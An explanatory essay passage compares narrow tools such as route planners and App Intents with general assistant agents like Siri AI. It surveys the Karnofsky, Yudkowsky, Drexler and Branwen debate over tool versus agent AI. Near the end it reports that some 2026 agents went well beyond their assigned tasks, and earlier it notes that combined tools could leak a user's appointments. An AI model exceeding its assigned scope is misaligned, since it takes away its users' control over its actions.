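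An agent that uses the screen doesn't need developers to expose their apps' actions. It could open the time-tracking app and press the right buttons without a schema from Apple. However, it is slower than a direct request, and a redesigned screen can cause it to make mistakes. It is also limited to what the app can do, so it can't select smooth roads if the map's menu has no switch for them.

### Why the narrow components remain

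Speed is one reason to keep a separate route planner. By the measurements given earlier, customizable route planning could answer roughly 600 route queries across Western Europe in the time Claude Haiku 4.5, called over the internet, took to choose one intent, although the tasks and hardware differ. A delivery company that needs millions of travel times has little reason to ask a language model for each one.

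The planner is also exact. It always finds the route with the lowest total weight in its data, whereas a language model working from memory could invent a turn or overlook a closed road. A narrow component is also easier to test. Apple lets developers run an app's actions with chosen inputs and check the results without involving Siri. If an action works on its own but the spoken request fails, the developer knows to check how Siri interpreted the words or found the content.

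A separate component also limits the effects of a mistake. A tool that returns routes can't send an email, no matter what the model writes in its request. Apple adds further checks when developers build their apps. For example, an app that lets Siri send messages must also let it draft them, because Siri may need to show the user a draft to confirm.

These limits apply to each tool separately, but tools can do more in combination. Reading a calendar and sending a message are each harmless alone, but a model that can do both can send someone's appointments to a stranger. Testing each tool doesn't test all the ways a model might combine them. Developers no longer have to write commands for thousands of combinations, but they now have to check those combinations.

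The older arrangement may still be better for some commands. A person who mostly sets timers and opens the garage gains little from a model that can search ten years of email, and may wait longer for a response. Apple lets users switch back to the earlier version, which it calls Siri Classic.

### Tools, services and agents

People were arguing about how far AI should act on its own before language models directed route planners. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but presents the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google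 Maps, which plans routes much better than people do but lets a driver ignore its suggestion or ask for another.

Karnofsky suggested that even extremely capable AI could work as a tool, and that researchers who worried about powerful agents had overlooked this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those researchers, replied that checking a driving route is easy compared with checking a plan for something far more complicated, which a person might approve without understanding its consequences. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people can evaluate a tool's recommendations, as they mostly can with driving routes.

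In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that very general abilities could come from many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might translate text and another design a circuit. When people needed a new service, existing ones would help develop and test it. On this view, a society could have AI for almost any task without building an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own.

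Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. A tool has to wait for a person to read its output, decide and act, so a system that can act directly will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also argued that the ability to choose actions improves thinking and learning. An agent can decide which data to examine, how long to work on a problem, and when to use a database or another program. The tool calls in the dying-phone example are actions of this kind, since the model chose to read the reviews before it recommended a place.

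The products of 2026 support parts of each argument. The route planner is still the kind of tool Karnofsky described, and App Intents look much like Drexler's bounded services. But a general-purpose model now selects which of them to use, and much of the praise for Siri AI is for the steps it saves. Pogue reports having largely stopped opening apps. Branwen expected this advantage, although Siri still acts on one request at a time and waits for confirmation before some actions.

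In 2026, some agents with more autonomy went well beyond their assigned tasks. Drexler's proposal would address this by limiting each task's scope and resources, so it matters who assigns the tasks and grants the permissions. If a person approves each message or payment, the system stays close to Karnofsky's tool, though each approval takes a few seconds. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls an hour can't wait for a person to approve each one, so its users will be tempted to approve whole categories of action in advance.
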